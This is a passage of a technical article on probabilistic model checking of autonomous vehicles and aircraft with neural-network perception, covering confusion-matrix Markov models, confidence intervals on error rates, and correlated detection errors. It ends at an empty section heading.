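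Two simpler calculations give results far from 2.8%. Treating the approach as a single decision gives 10%, and assuming that the car fails only if the classifier misses all four times gives 0.01%. At low miss rates the 3m² term dominates, so halving the miss rate to 5% cuts the failure probability to about a quarter, 0.7%. Above a miss rate of 50%, the four looks are worse than a single decision, because the car needs two detections in a row. YOLOv3 missed 80% of the pedestrians within 10 metres in the nuScenes test, and at that rate this car would fail 90% of the time.

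A model checker can also compute the answer backwards. It assigns a failure probability of 1 to a car still moving with no looks left and 0 to a stopped car. For each earlier look, it averages the failure probabilities of the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities. With a miss rate of 10%, this gives:

| Looks left | Failure probability at speed 2 | Failure probability at speed 1 |
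|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 10% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 1.09% |

A single calculation gives the probability of failure from every starting point. A car that first sees the pedestrian when it has two looks left, perhaps because a parked van blocked the view, fails 19% of the time at speed 2 and 10% at speed 1. For requirements with no time limit, the model checker solves the same averaging equations simultaneously instead of one step at a time.

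The 2.8% can now replace the miss rate in the product for a single decision. If a pedestrian is waiting at one approach in 50, the car fails to stop for a pedestrian in 0.02 × 0.028 = 0.056% of all approaches, or about one in 1,800.

### A car approaching a crossing

The four-look example ignores distance. The car study in the 2021 paper includes the car's position, so a faster car gets fewer looks before it arrives. The road has 65 cells, with a sidewalk beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, the car must stop at cell 56. If the sidewalk is empty or holds another object, the car must not stop there. It must never stop before cell 56. With speeds from 0 to 10 cells per step, there are 65 × 11 = 715 combinations of position and speed, which the model checker Storm can handle easily.

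At each step the car can change its speed by one. A report of "object" makes it slow down until it reaches speed 1, and "empty" makes it accelerate to its top speed. A report of "pedestrian" activates a controller that a program named TuLiP generated from the requirements, with a guarantee that the car would meet them if every report were correct. The study used an illustrative confusion matrix:

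| True class | Reported pedestrian | Reported object | Reported empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The recall for pedestrians is only 67%, so the trends matter more than the levels. The car was most likely to stop correctly when its top speed was 1. At that speed it can stop in a single step, so only the last report before cell 56 matters, and the chance of a correct stop equals the recall. Higher top speeds generally lowered the chance, and so did higher starting speeds. A high top speed hardly affected a car that started slowly, because the car would have needed several wrong "empty" reports in a row to reach it. The probability of three in a row is (3/15)³, or 0.8%.

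The case with a starting speed and top speed of 10 can be worked by hand. If the car slows by one at every step, it travels 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which takes it from cell 1 exactly to cell 56. It has no distance to spare, so all ten reports must slow it down. For the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "object" both do so, with a combined probability of 12/15. At the tenth step the car is at speed 1, where "object" would let it roll on, so only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping correctly is therefore

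(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895.

Mistaking the pedestrian for an object helps this car. If only "pedestrian" reports slowed it, the probability would be (10/15)¹⁰, or 1.7%, about a fifth as high. An analyst who combined "object" and "empty" into a single miss rate would lose this difference. The effect also explains the odd result that, with a top speed of 10, the car did slightly better starting at 10 than at 9.

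The preprint by Badithela and colleagues gives this product as 0.895, which would mean the car usually stops, when in fact it usually fails. The conference version gives the correct value, 0.0895. The preprint's value is impossible because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor, here 0.667.

The printed requirements also need checking. The 2021 text forbids the car to stop before cell 56, but the accompanying formula also forbids it to stop at cell 56, where another formula requires it to stop for a pedestrian. Taken literally, the two formulas would make the probability of success zero, so the published results must rest on the version in the text. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* corrects the range of cells, but its formula for pedestrians requires only that the car be stopped whenever it is in the cell before the crossing. A car that moves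 three cells in one step can skip that cell and still satisfy the formula. The 2021 formula prevents this by also ruling out every later cell.

### Why higher recall can make another requirement harder to meet

When no pedestrian is present, speed has the opposite effect. A car with a higher top speed is less likely to stop needlessly, because a few false "pedestrian" reports cannot stop it in time. A car with a top speed of 1 is the most likely to do so, because one false report just before cell 56 stops it. If there is an object on the sidewalk, that false report occurs with probability 2/15, so the car meets the requirement 87% of the time.

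Correct reports can also contribute to needless stops. When the classifier correctly reports an object, the car slows to speed 1, and from there a single false "pedestrian" report can stop it. When the sidewalk is empty, correct reports keep the car moving fast. The study accordingly found that the car was less likely to stop needlessly when the sidewalk was empty than when it held an object.

Badithela and colleagues then varied the classifier while keeping the car's top speed at 5. They constructed confusion matrices for several pairs of precision and recall, pairing higher recall with lower precision, as typically happens when engineers adjust a classifier's threshold. With higher recall, the car stopped more often for pedestrians, but also more often for objects or for nothing. Maximising recall, a common aim in safety-critical systems, therefore made one of the car's requirements harder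 to meet.

The four-look car example shows how large such a trade-off can be. When no pedestrian is present, the car stops needlessly if it gets two false "pedestrian" reports in a row. With a false-alarm rate of f, this has probability 3f² − 2f³, the same formula as before with f in place of m. The table compares two settings, using the 2021 study's relation between precision, recall and false alarms (which gives ordinary precision if the three classes are equally common).

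| Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | Fails to stop for a pedestrian | Stops for nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 4.4% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 70% | 20.4% | 0.7% | 10.7% |

The second setting may well be the better choice, since hitting a pedestrian is far worse than stopping without cause. But most approaches may have no pedestrian, so needless stops could be much more frequent overall, and a car that stops without warning can be hit from behind. Choosing an operating point requires both the two probabilities from the model and a judgement about how much of each failure is acceptable.

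### TaxiNet without its run-time check

The TaxiNet model applies the same method to a system that must control both position and heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues use three heading classes and divide the aircraft's position into five bands. The central band extends 1.6 metres to either side of the centre line, and the two bands beyond it on each side end at 4.8 and 8 metres. This gives 15 true states in which the aircraft is within its limits. The model computes the probability of breaking each of Boeing's two limits, which are 8 metres for position and 35 degrees for heading.

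Each quantity has its own confusion matrix. To keep the chain simple, Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the two errors as independent, so the probability of a pair of reports is

P(reported position, reported heading) = α(true position, reported position) × α(true heading, reported heading).

This formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that the network is no more likely to misclassify heading in images where it misclassifies position, but glare could easily cause both errors at once. The second is that the heading error rates are the same in every position, though a picture taken 7 metres off the line looks quite different from one taken on it.

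Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a single matrix for pairs would remove both assumptions. It would have 15 rows and 225 cells, compared with 34 cells in the two separate matrices. The 11,108 test images would average about 740 per row, but rows for rare combinations could have far fewer. Using separate matrices could shift the result in either direction, because the controller uses both reports to choose a turn, and two simultaneous errors may reinforce or cancel each other.

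The study presents its failure probabilities as curves, without printing the values. The preprint by Păsăreanu and colleagues includes the model's code, however, and calculating from the version without a run-time check gives these figures:

| Run-length setting N | Control steps | Leaves the taxiway | Exceeds 35 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 9 | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| 30 | 29 | about 21% | about 25% |

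The probabilities are high because a network that recognises only 52% of right headings repeatedly gives the controller wrong information. They also depend heavily on the length of the run. Between 9 and 29 steps, each extra step adds an average of about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of leaving the taxiway and 0.8 points to the chance of turning too far. The model leaves out the aircraft's speed, so steps cannot be converted directly into metres of taxiway.

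The table does not give the probability that a run ends in either kind of failure. For 29 steps, this probability is between about 25%, if every run that leaves the taxiway also exceeds the angle, and about 46%, if no run does both. The analyst can use the model checker to compute the exact probability of reaching either failure. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* uses the same position and heading classes but combines the two failures into a single error state, which gives the overall probability directly.

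Wide bands also distort how the model represents the aircraft's movement, and the confusion matrix cannot correct this. If an aircraft drifts half a metre outward, it enters the next band only if it started near the outer edge of its current one. The TaxiNet model has one fixed rule for moving between bands, so it treats all aircraft in the same band alike.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this mismatch. It starts from a Markov chain whose states pair the system's true state with the perception system's estimate. Because current tools struggle to check chains with continuous states, it groups the values into a finite set of bands and builds a Markov decision process. This model can allow several moves from one state without assigning them probabilities, so an aircraft near the middle of a band and one near its edge no longer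 need to share a rule. A model checker can then compute the failure probability, assuming the worst choice at each step. The model is meant to include everything the real system could do, which makes its safety estimate conservative. The disadvantage is that the worst case may combine moves that no real aircraft could make in succession, and wider bands allow more of these combinations.

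## Allowing for limited test data

The four-look car fails 2.8% of the time if its classifier misses exactly 10% of pedestrians, but a test can only estimate that rate. If the 10% comes from 100 misses in 1,000 images, another 1,000 images might well have produced 91 or 108, and each count would give a different failure probability.

A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a test result. For a single rate, analysts often use the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval. If a test of 1,000 images produces 100 misses, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 8.2% to 12.0%. If the true rate were 8.2%, such a test would produce 100 or more misses only 2.5% of the time. If it were 12.0%, the test would produce 100 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. *Confidence Intervals*, a page in the manual for the model checker UPPAAL, explains that the true rate is a fixed number. The remaining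 5% is the risk that the interval fails to include it.

The car's failure probability, 3m² − 2m³, rises with the miss rate m, so the analyst can put the two ends of the interval for m into the formula to get bounds on the failure probability. The table shows these bounds for three test sizes, each with an estimated miss rate of 10%.

| Misses / images | 95% interval, miss rate | Resulting interval, failure probability |
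|---|---|---|
| 10 / 100 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 0.7% to 8.2% |
| 100 / 1,000 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 1.9% to 4.0% |
| 1,000 / 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 2.5% to 3.1% |

With 1,000 images, the upper end of the miss rate is 20% above its estimate, but the upper end of the failure probability is 43% above its estimate. Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, warned that verification compounds errors in the models' inputs because the models are nonlinear. The four-look formula roughly squares the miss rate, which doubles a small relative error. If a system fails only after ten misses in a row, the same 20% error in the miss rate makes the upper end of the failure probability more than six times its estimate.

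A single figure misleads most when a requirement falls inside the interval. If the car must fail less than 3.5% of the time, the estimate of 2.8% suggests that it passes, but the data are also compatible with 4.0%. *Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a web server that must succeed at least 92% of the time. An interval from 76% to 98% doesn't show whether it does. The analyst can also calculate how confident the data allow us to be that a requirement is met, a problem that Alasmari takes up in a later thesis. For the car, 100 misses in 1,000 images give about 88% confidence that the failure rate is below 3.5%.

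Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many images. According to the UPPAAL manual, ln(2/α) / (2ε²) samples are enough to estimate any rate within ε with a risk of error α. For one percentage point and a 5% risk, that is 18,445 samples. Rates far from 50% need fewer. At a miss rate of 10%, an exact interval comes within about two points with 1,000 images, while the formula gives 4,612.

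### Cells with a count of zero

TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, so the model gives that mistake a probability of zero. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no such mistake would be (1 − r)²¹⁰¹, which falls to 5% when r is 0.14%. The rate is therefore at most 0.14%, with 95% confidence. For a zero count in n images, this upper limit is approximately 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would therefore take about three million images without a mistake.

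This zero has a moderate effect. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft that is on the centre line and pointing left can turn too far left at the next step only if the network places it to the right of the line and reports its heading as straight. The probability of this is 0.148 × 0.043, or 0.64%. Reporting the heading as right would cause the same turn almost every time, so allowing a 0.14% probability for that mistake raises the chance of failure to 0.78%.

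Nine of the 34 cells in TaxiNet's two confusion matrices are empty, and some of these are based on far fewer images than others. Only 398 images show the aircraft in the outermost band on the left. The network placed none of them to the right of the line, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of that error is 0.75%. When the aircraft is in that band and pointing straight ahead, its modeled chance of leaving the taxiway at the next step is 0.8%. Raising the error rate from zero to the upper limit increases that chance to 1.3%.

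Păsăreanu and colleagues take the empty cells as a sign that the network does not make blatant left-right mistakes, and suggest that formal proofs might rule some of these mistakes out. The neighbouring row gives reason for caution, because the network placed four of the 2,693 images from the inner left band to the right of the line. At that rate, more than half of all tests with 398 images would show no such mistake.

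Their confidence analysis nevertheless leaves out the empty cells, because including them slowed one calculation from 6 seconds to 141 and made most other calculations impossible. They found little difference in the one case they could run both ways. But that case concerned the heading limit over two control steps, and an aircraft that starts on the centre line needs two steps just to reach an outermost band, so the comparison could not show how leaving out the empty cells affects the results for leaving the taxiway.

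### Several uncertain rates at once

TaxiNet's matrices have eight rows, each estimated separately. If the analyst computes a 95% interval for each row independently, the chance that all eight intervals are right may be only 0.95⁸, or 66%. To be 95% confident in the whole model, the analyst has to divide the 5% allowance for error among the rows. Giving each row 5%/8 means using 99.4% intervals. For 100 errors in 1,000 images, this widens the interval from 8.2–12.0% to about 7.6–12.9%. The division works even if the rows are not independent, because the chance that at least one interval is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

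The next step is to find the highest failure probability that the intervals allow. Setting every error rate to its upper end may not give it. Suppose a car must pass a parked cart without stopping. As in the 2021 car study, a report of "object" slows the car to speed 1 or keeps it there, "empty" speeds it up, and a false report of "pedestrian" slows it by one. If the car starts at speed 2 and gets two looks, it stops needlessly only when the first report is not "empty" and the second is "pedestrian". The probability of this is (1 − e) × p, where e and p are the rates at which the classifier reports the cart as "empty" and as "pedestrian", so it is highest when e is at its lower end and p is at its upper end.

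If each of these rates lies between 10% and 17%, assuming 17% for both would understate the risk of a needless stop. The car stops needlessly 14.1% of the time when both rates are 17%, but 15.3% of the time when p is 17% and e is 10%. A lower e raises the figure because mistaking the cart for empty road keeps the car moving fast enough that a false alarm doesn't bring it to a stop.

### Markov chains with interval probabilities

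In a larger model, nobody can tell by inspection which errors help, so the analyst leaves the search to a model checker. An interval Markov chain has the same states as an ordinary one, but each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The model checker works backwards, as it did for the four-look car. At each state, it first gives every possible next state the lowest probability in its range. It then assigns the remaining probability, starting with the next state from which failure is most likely and filling each range to its upper end before moving on. The probabilities sum to one, and the result is the highest failure probability that the ranges permit.

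This search can choose a different rate each time, though a real classifier has one rate for a given kind of image. Suppose a system fails if the classifier detects a pedestrian at the first look and misses her at the second. If the same miss rate, between 8.2% and 12.0%, applies to both looks, the highest probability of failure is 0.880 × 0.120, or 10.6%. An interval chain can use 8.2% for the first look and 12.0% for the second, which gives 11.0%. This is still a valid upper limit, but it is higher than necessary.

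*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* fits exact intervals to the decision process described in the previous section, so that the model checker computes the result for both the worst move and the worst probabilities. In one test, a simulated agent walked towards a waypoint that it could locate only roughly. The agent succeeded in all 1,000 runs, while the model's guaranteed probability of success was only 58%. Shrinking the grid squares from 1.0 to 0.5 units raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6% to 99.98% in one comparison, although the main results, also with squares of 0.5 units, range from 69% to 84% depending on the starting point.

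The printed algorithm is less conservative than its theorem requires. It computes intervals only for reports that occurred in the data, so an empty cell still gets a probability of zero. It also divides the error allowance among the possible reports within a row but not among the rows. With 576 squares and a 5% allowance for each row, up to 29 rows on average could have a wrong interval.

### FACT and the TaxiNet intervals

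FACT (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016) is a program that avoids the problem of changing rates by treating each unknown rate as one fixed number. It takes the counts for each row, a property, a confidence level, and a Markov chain with letters in place of the unknown probabilities. It works in four steps.

1. A model checker turns the property into a formula in those letters.
2. FACT computes intervals for all the entries of each row together. With m rows and an overall confidence level c, each row gets the level c^(1/m), because the method assumes that the rows are statistically independent.
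3. An optimiser finds the lowest and highest values of the formula within those intervals.
4. If the user asks for it, FACT tries other ways of sharing out the confidence among the rows.

The formula in step 1 is often short. For example, a software service may either succeed, with probability x₁, or time out, with probability x₂. After a time-out, it tries again with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up. The probability f that it never succeeds satisfies f = x₂(0.9 + 0.1f), which gives f = 9x₂ / (10x₁ + 9x₂). With 3,747 successes and 125 time-outs, f is about 2.9%. Steps 2 and 3 then replace this figure with an interval.

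Step 4 helps because rows differ in how much data they have and how strongly they affect the result. FACT can set a higher confidence level for a row with plenty of data, where doing so barely widens the interval, and a lower one for a row with little data. This narrowed the final interval by up to 14% in the developers' case studies. The step is off by default because it repeats the calculation for every division of confidence among the rows that it tries.

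Păsăreanu and colleagues ran FACT on the TaxiNet model at confidence levels from 0.95 to 0.99. They used a run-length setting of 4, which means three control steps, and showed the intervals only as plots. The table gives approximate intervals calculated from their published counts with the usual large-sample formula for sampling error.

| Failure within three control steps | Estimate | 95% interval | 99% interval |
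|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.80% to 1.03% | 0.76% to 1.07% |
| Exceeds 35 degrees | 1.72% | 1.47% to 1.96% | 1.40% to 2.04% |

FACT's own intervals should be somewhat wider, because they allow for every row being off in the most harmful direction at once. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% changes little here. The study gives no intervals for runs of 29 steps, where the estimates are far higher. For a third property, with a probability of around one in a million, some of FACT's intervals did not widen as the confidence level rose. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect the optimiser caused this. The problem matters because safety targets are often that small.

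The same calculation shows where more test images would help. Right headings, with 1,972 images, account for about 83% of the sampling variance in the heading result and 72% in the taxiway result. More images of aircraft pointing straight ahead would barely narrow either interval. Alasmari and colleagues automate this choice in VERACITY, a tool that alternates between computing the interval and collecting more data. Each round, it selects the next component to test by weighing how strongly the component affects the property against the cost of testing it. The tool is designed to stop testing once the requirement lies outside the interval.

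### Conservative perception models

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) identify two gaps between a confusion matrix and the real system. One is sampling error. The other is that detection changes continuously with distance, while a matrix gives one rate for a whole distance band. They argue that the distance-based matrices of Badithela and colleagues allow for neither gap, so an analysis using them could certify an unsafe system. They consider that the TaxiNet study allows for sampling error but not for variation within a band.

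In their method, the analyst divides the distances into bins, computes an exact interval for the detection rate in each bin, and then widens every interval to allow for changes within the bin. For an overall risk of error α across B bins, the analyst allows each interval a risk of α/B.

To decide how much to widen each bin's interval, the analyst fits an S-shaped curve (a logistic regression) of detection probability against distance, using all the data. If the curve changes by δ across a bin, the analyst moves both ends of that bin's interval outwards by δ. The interval needs widening because the exact interval covers only the average rate in the bin. Widening by δ is enough because no point in the bin can differ from that average by more than the full change across it.

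Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the system's true probability of staying safe lies within the range that the model checker computes. The proof assumes that the model of the car's motion includes everything the car can do, and that detection really changes by no more than δ within each bin. A smooth curve could miss a short stretch of road where the detector suddenly fails, for instance because the obstacle no longer fits in the picture. They report that the assumption about δ largely held in their case studies and leave its theory to later work.

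Both case studies concern a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle and stop at least 5 metres short of it. The car starts 50 metres away at 20 metres per second and brakes only when it detects the obstacle, lightly or fully depending on speed and distance. In the first study, a known formula replaces the camera and the neural network:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))),

where x is the distance in metres. The detection probability is 18% at 50 metres, 50% at 35 and 92% at 10.

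Cleaveland and colleagues knew the true formula, so they could check each model's answer. Their range contained the true safety probability at every bin width, but without the widening step it did so only for very narrow bins. The fitted curve with its own confidence interval also did well, but the test was easy because the true formula has exactly the shape that the curve assumes.

The second study used the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and a version of the YOLO11 neural network as the detector. For the detection data, a car drove towards the Prius 500 times at a steady 6 metres per second, which produced 181,000 images. In another 500 runs with the braking system on, the car crashed 330 times. The true chance of a crash was therefore between 62% and 70%, with 95% confidence.

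At every bin width, the range from the full method contained the whole interval for the true safety probability. The result from the model with plain rates and no intervals never contained the true value. The model with intervals but no widening again worked only for small bins. The fitted curve, which had done well in the synthetic test, failed for small bins. This is good evidence that plain rates can give a wrong answer about the system, though it comes from one obstacle and one starting speed.

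This caution makes the ranges wide, especially for large bins. In the synthetic study, the detection probability falls from 62% to 38% between 30 and 40 metres. If those 10 metres form one bin, the method adds 24 points at each end of the interval. Even with unlimited data, the model's range for the rate would be about 25% to 75%, twice the true spread. Bins one metre wide would need only about 2 points of widening, but each would hold a tenth of the images, so its exact interval would be wider. The analyst has to choose a bin width between these extremes. Cleaveland and colleagues also tried adding only 70% of δ, and the range still contained the true value in their test, but the proof does not cover this smaller margin.

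### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analyst describes the unknown rates with a probability distribution and updates it with the test counts. For a row of a confusion matrix, the natural choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which the 2025 paper on unified verification and validation uses to check a model against new data. The analyst starts with an imaginary count of one in every cell, which treats all possible rows as equally likely, and then adds the test counts.

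TaxiNet's row for left headings then becomes 92 straight, 2,011 left and 1 right. The cell that was empty now has an average rate of 1 in 2,104, or 0.05%. Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.14%. This limit matches the earlier one, but the 95% is now a probability about the rate itself.

The analyst carries this uncertainty through to the system by drawing a few thousand complete matrices from the distribution and running the model checker on each. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. Because each draw varies all the rows together, the analyst doesn't have to divide an error allowance among them. The interval is usually narrower than a worst-case range, since the rates are unlikely to all be at their most harmful values at once.

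The average of the draws can differ from the plain estimate. For the four-look car with 100 misses in 1,000 images, the average is 2.9% instead of 2.8%. With 10 misses in 100, it is 3.5%, partly because the imaginary counts raise the miss rate slightly. The failure curve also bends upwards, so a miss rate above the estimate adds more risk than an equally likely rate below it removes.

The starting assumption matters most where data are scarce. If the analyst used a single TaxiNet matrix for pairs of position and heading, each row would have 15 cells and therefore 15 imaginary images, one per cell. In a row with only 30 real images, the imaginary ones would make up a third of the total. The analyst should then repeat the calculation with a different starting count, such as 0.1 per cell, and see how much the result changes.

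### Video frames are not independent samples

All these intervals account only for sampling error, and they assume that the test images are independent. If every test image shows a dry road, adding more images will narrow the interval around a rate that may be wrong in rain. If the images come from video, the intervals are too narrow even for a dry road, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. If the classifier misses a pedestrian in one frame because of her dark coat, it will probably miss her in the next.

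Survey statisticians correct for this with the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry the same information. For n frames in clips of k frames each, it is

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how alike the results within a clip are, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for identical results. Suppose the 1,000 images for the four-look car came from 50 clips of 20 frames, with ρ = 0.5. They would be worth about 95 independent images. The interval for the failure probability would then be close to the one for 10 misses in 100, about 0.7% to 8.2%, instead of 1.9% to 4.0%.

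The 181,000 CARLA images came from only 500 drives, with 362 images per drive taken about 60 centimetres apart. A bin 5 metres wide would hold roughly 4,300 images, and the exact interval treats each as an independent sample. At a detection rate of 50%, this gives a 95% margin of 1.5 percentage points, before any division of the error allowance. If all the images from each drive through the bin gave the same result, there would be only 500 independent samples, and the margin would be 4.4 points. The true margin is between these two values. The 500 braking runs do not have this problem, because each run counts once, as a crash or a safe stop.

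Road data have the same problem. The 6,019 nuScenes scans used to test PointPillars come from about 150 scenes, so the 2,907 pedestrian sightings within 10 metres include many of the same people. If the sightings are treated as independent, the margin of error on the 64% recall is under 2 percentage points. With 150 independent results, it would be nearly 8.

An analyst can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole drives. From 500 drives, the analyst draws 500 at random, allowing repeats, builds a confusion matrix from all their frames, and computes the system's failure probability. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range of failure probabilities that reflects how much the drives differ. The analyst needs to know which drive each image came from, which a published confusion matrix does not show. Resampling also cannot fill an empty cell, because an error that occurred in none of the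 drives will not appear in any resample. For those cells the analyst can still use the 3/n limit, with n as the number of drives that included the true class. This limits the share of drives with at least one such error, so it is a cautious limit on the rate per frame if the drives contribute similar numbers of frames.

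## Checking whether errors occur together

Clustered errors in the test data widen the confidence interval around a miss rate. Clustering in operation also changes the system's failure probability, even if the analyst knows the miss rate exactly.

The Markov chains described so far assume independence, meaning that, given the true state, an error at one look makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely. The analyst relies on this assumption when multiplying rates along a path. For the four-look car, the probability of four straight misses is m⁴ only if the classifier is no more likely to miss a pedestrian it has already missed three times than one it has just detected. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their test images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. If so, the measured rates are sound for a single photograph, but errors may still occur together in successive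 photographs of the same taxiway.

### One matrix, three failure probabilities

Suppose testers take four images of each of 250 pedestrians, and the classifier misses the pedestrian in 100 of the 1,000 images. The table gives the expected number of pedestrians missed 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 times under three error patterns that produce the same confusion matrix.

| Misses out of four | Independent misses | 5% of pedestrians always missed | All four looks agree |
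|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 191 | 225 |
| 1 | 73 | 42 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Car fails to stop | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |

In the middle pattern, the classifier always misses 5% of pedestrians, perhaps because of their dark clothing. It misses the others in 5.26% of images, which keeps the overall miss rate at 10%. The car's failure probability is then

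0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.0526² − 2 × 0.0526³) ≈ 5.8%.

The matrix contains 900 detections and 100 misses in every case. It doesn't record which pedestrian an image shows or the order of the images, so testers could shuffle all 1,000 images and get the same counts.

Clustered errors make a system less safe if it fails only after several errors, but they make it safer if a single error is enough to cause failure. The car in the 2021 study is an example of the second case when it starts at speed 10, because it must slow down after every one of ten reports. The first nine may be "pedestrian" or "object" (80% together), but the last must be "pedestrian" (67%). With independent errors, the car stops correctly only 0.8⁹ × 0.67, or 9%, of the time. If all ten reports were always the same, it would stop correctly whenever that report was "pedestrian", or 67% of the time.

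### How much the assumption saves in testing

Suppose the four-look car may fail at most once in a million approaches to a pedestrian. If misses are independent, setting 3m² equal to one in a million gives a miss rate of 0.058%. By the 3/n rule, about 5,200 images without a miss support that rate with 95% confidence. Without the independence assumption, testers would have to observe about three million whole approaches without a failure to support the one-in-a-million limit with the same confidence.

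A small departure from independence is enough to invalidate the claim. If one miss in 100 involves a pedestrian whom the classifier misses at every look, the failure probability rises to about 7 in a million. If all the misses are of that kind, it is 577 in a million. The test on 5,200 images cannot rule out either case, because it produced no misses and so provides no evidence of how misses cluster.

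### Successive frames

In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) describe detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". They give an example from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, in which a lidar-based detector stops detecting a car for three scans and then detects it again. The likely causes are the car's distance and its black surfaces, which absorb laser light.

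Whether misses occur together matters for a tracker, a program that combines detections over time to estimate which objects are present. Suppose the tracker gives a 99.9% probability that the car is present, and assumes that misses are independent and each has a probability of 5%. Three misses in a row would have a probability of only 1 in 8,000 if the car were there, so the tracker lowers the car's probability of being present to 11%. Motro and Ghosh instead give each object a hidden property, "detectable", which tends to persist from one scan to the next. With their example settings, the probability is still 87.5% after the three misses.

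More recent evidence is indirect. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a detector's internal signals to predict which nuScenes frames contain missed objects. The monitor predicted misses one step ahead as well as it recognised current ones, and only modestly worse up to 1.5 seconds ahead. This suggests that the conditions behind misses often last for a second or more. But the monitor's labels do not identify which object was missed, so the result could also come from a busy street where the detector missed a different person each time.

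False alarms persist too. In another KITTI recording, the detector mistook a cluster that included a bicycle, a signpost and barrier poles for a vehicle in several successive scans. Motro and Ghosh found that allowing for persistent false alarms raised their tracking score, which combines misses, false alarms and confusions between objects, by 5 to 14 points. Allowing for persistent misses, through the "detectable" property, added at most 1.3 points. They suggest that their strongest detector left few unexpected misses to model, since the tracker already accounted for hidden objects. With a false-alarm rate of 4.4%, the four-look car stops needlessly in 0.6% of approaches if the alarms are independent, but in 4.4% if the same signpost triggers an alarm at every look.

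Repeating a measurement may therefore help less than a model predicts. In one version of the TaxiNet model, the system rejects doubtful photographs and takes new ones. Its check rejected 17.9% of the test images, and the model gives each new photograph the same chance of rejection, so the modelled probability of three rejections in a row is 0.6%. If glare caused the first rejection, however, it will probably still be there in the second photograph.

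### Objects in the same scene

The class-labelled method also multiplies error rates across the objects in a scene. Counts in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* allow a rough check of this step. Within 10 metres, PointPillars missed 36% of 2,907 pedestrians. Those pedestrians appeared in 1,168 scans, an average of 2.5 per scan. If each scan contained two or three of them and the misses were independent, the detector would report no pedestrians in about 9% of the scans. It reported none in 360 scans, or 31%.

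Uneven crowd sizes could explain part of the difference, because a detector is more likely to miss one person than everyone in a group. For crowd sizes to explain all of it, about 85% of the scans would have to contain a single pedestrian and the rest about eleven each. Dependent misses seem a more likely explanation, but confirming this would require knowing how many pedestrians were in each scan. Proposition labels avoid the problem within a group.

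### A classifier and its backup

When engineers add a second network, they can multiply the two miss rates only if the networks' errors are independent. In that case, two networks that each miss 10% of pedestrians would together miss only 1%. Developing the networks separately does not justify assuming independence. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of one program. They ran the versions on a million test inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

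This can happen without any contact between the developers, simply because some inputs are harder than others. Let h be the chance that a separately developed network misses a particular image. The chance that two such networks both miss a random image is

average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h.

Multiplying two networks' miss rates gives the correct rate at which both miss the same image only if every image is equally hard. Suppose each network misses 55% of the hardest tenth of images and 5% of the rest. Each misses 10% of images overall, but both miss the same image 3.25% of the time, not the 1% given by multiplying their miss rates.

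Neural networks also often share causes of error. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares how well five networks detect a stop sign. All five learned from the same image collection, COCO, and three belong to one family of designs. Poor light, for example from fog or a low sun, affected performance most. Testing on more images like those in COCO might not reveal a weakness that all five networks had learned from that collection.

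Vassilev and colleagues use the disagreement between the five networks as a rough measure of uncertainty. They set any confidence below 20% to zero, then compute the mean and standard deviation across the networks. Disagreement can reveal an error that one network makes alone, but not one that all five share. If all five miss a sign, for example, both numbers are zero, as they would be on a road without a sign.

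Testers should measure how much protection a backup adds by running both networks on the same images and counting the images that both miss. If each network misses 10% of 1,000 images and their errors are independent, about 10 joint misses are expected. The pattern with the hard images gives about 32. The safety analysis can use the measured joint miss rate instead of multiplying the two networks' miss rates.

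### Testing for dependence

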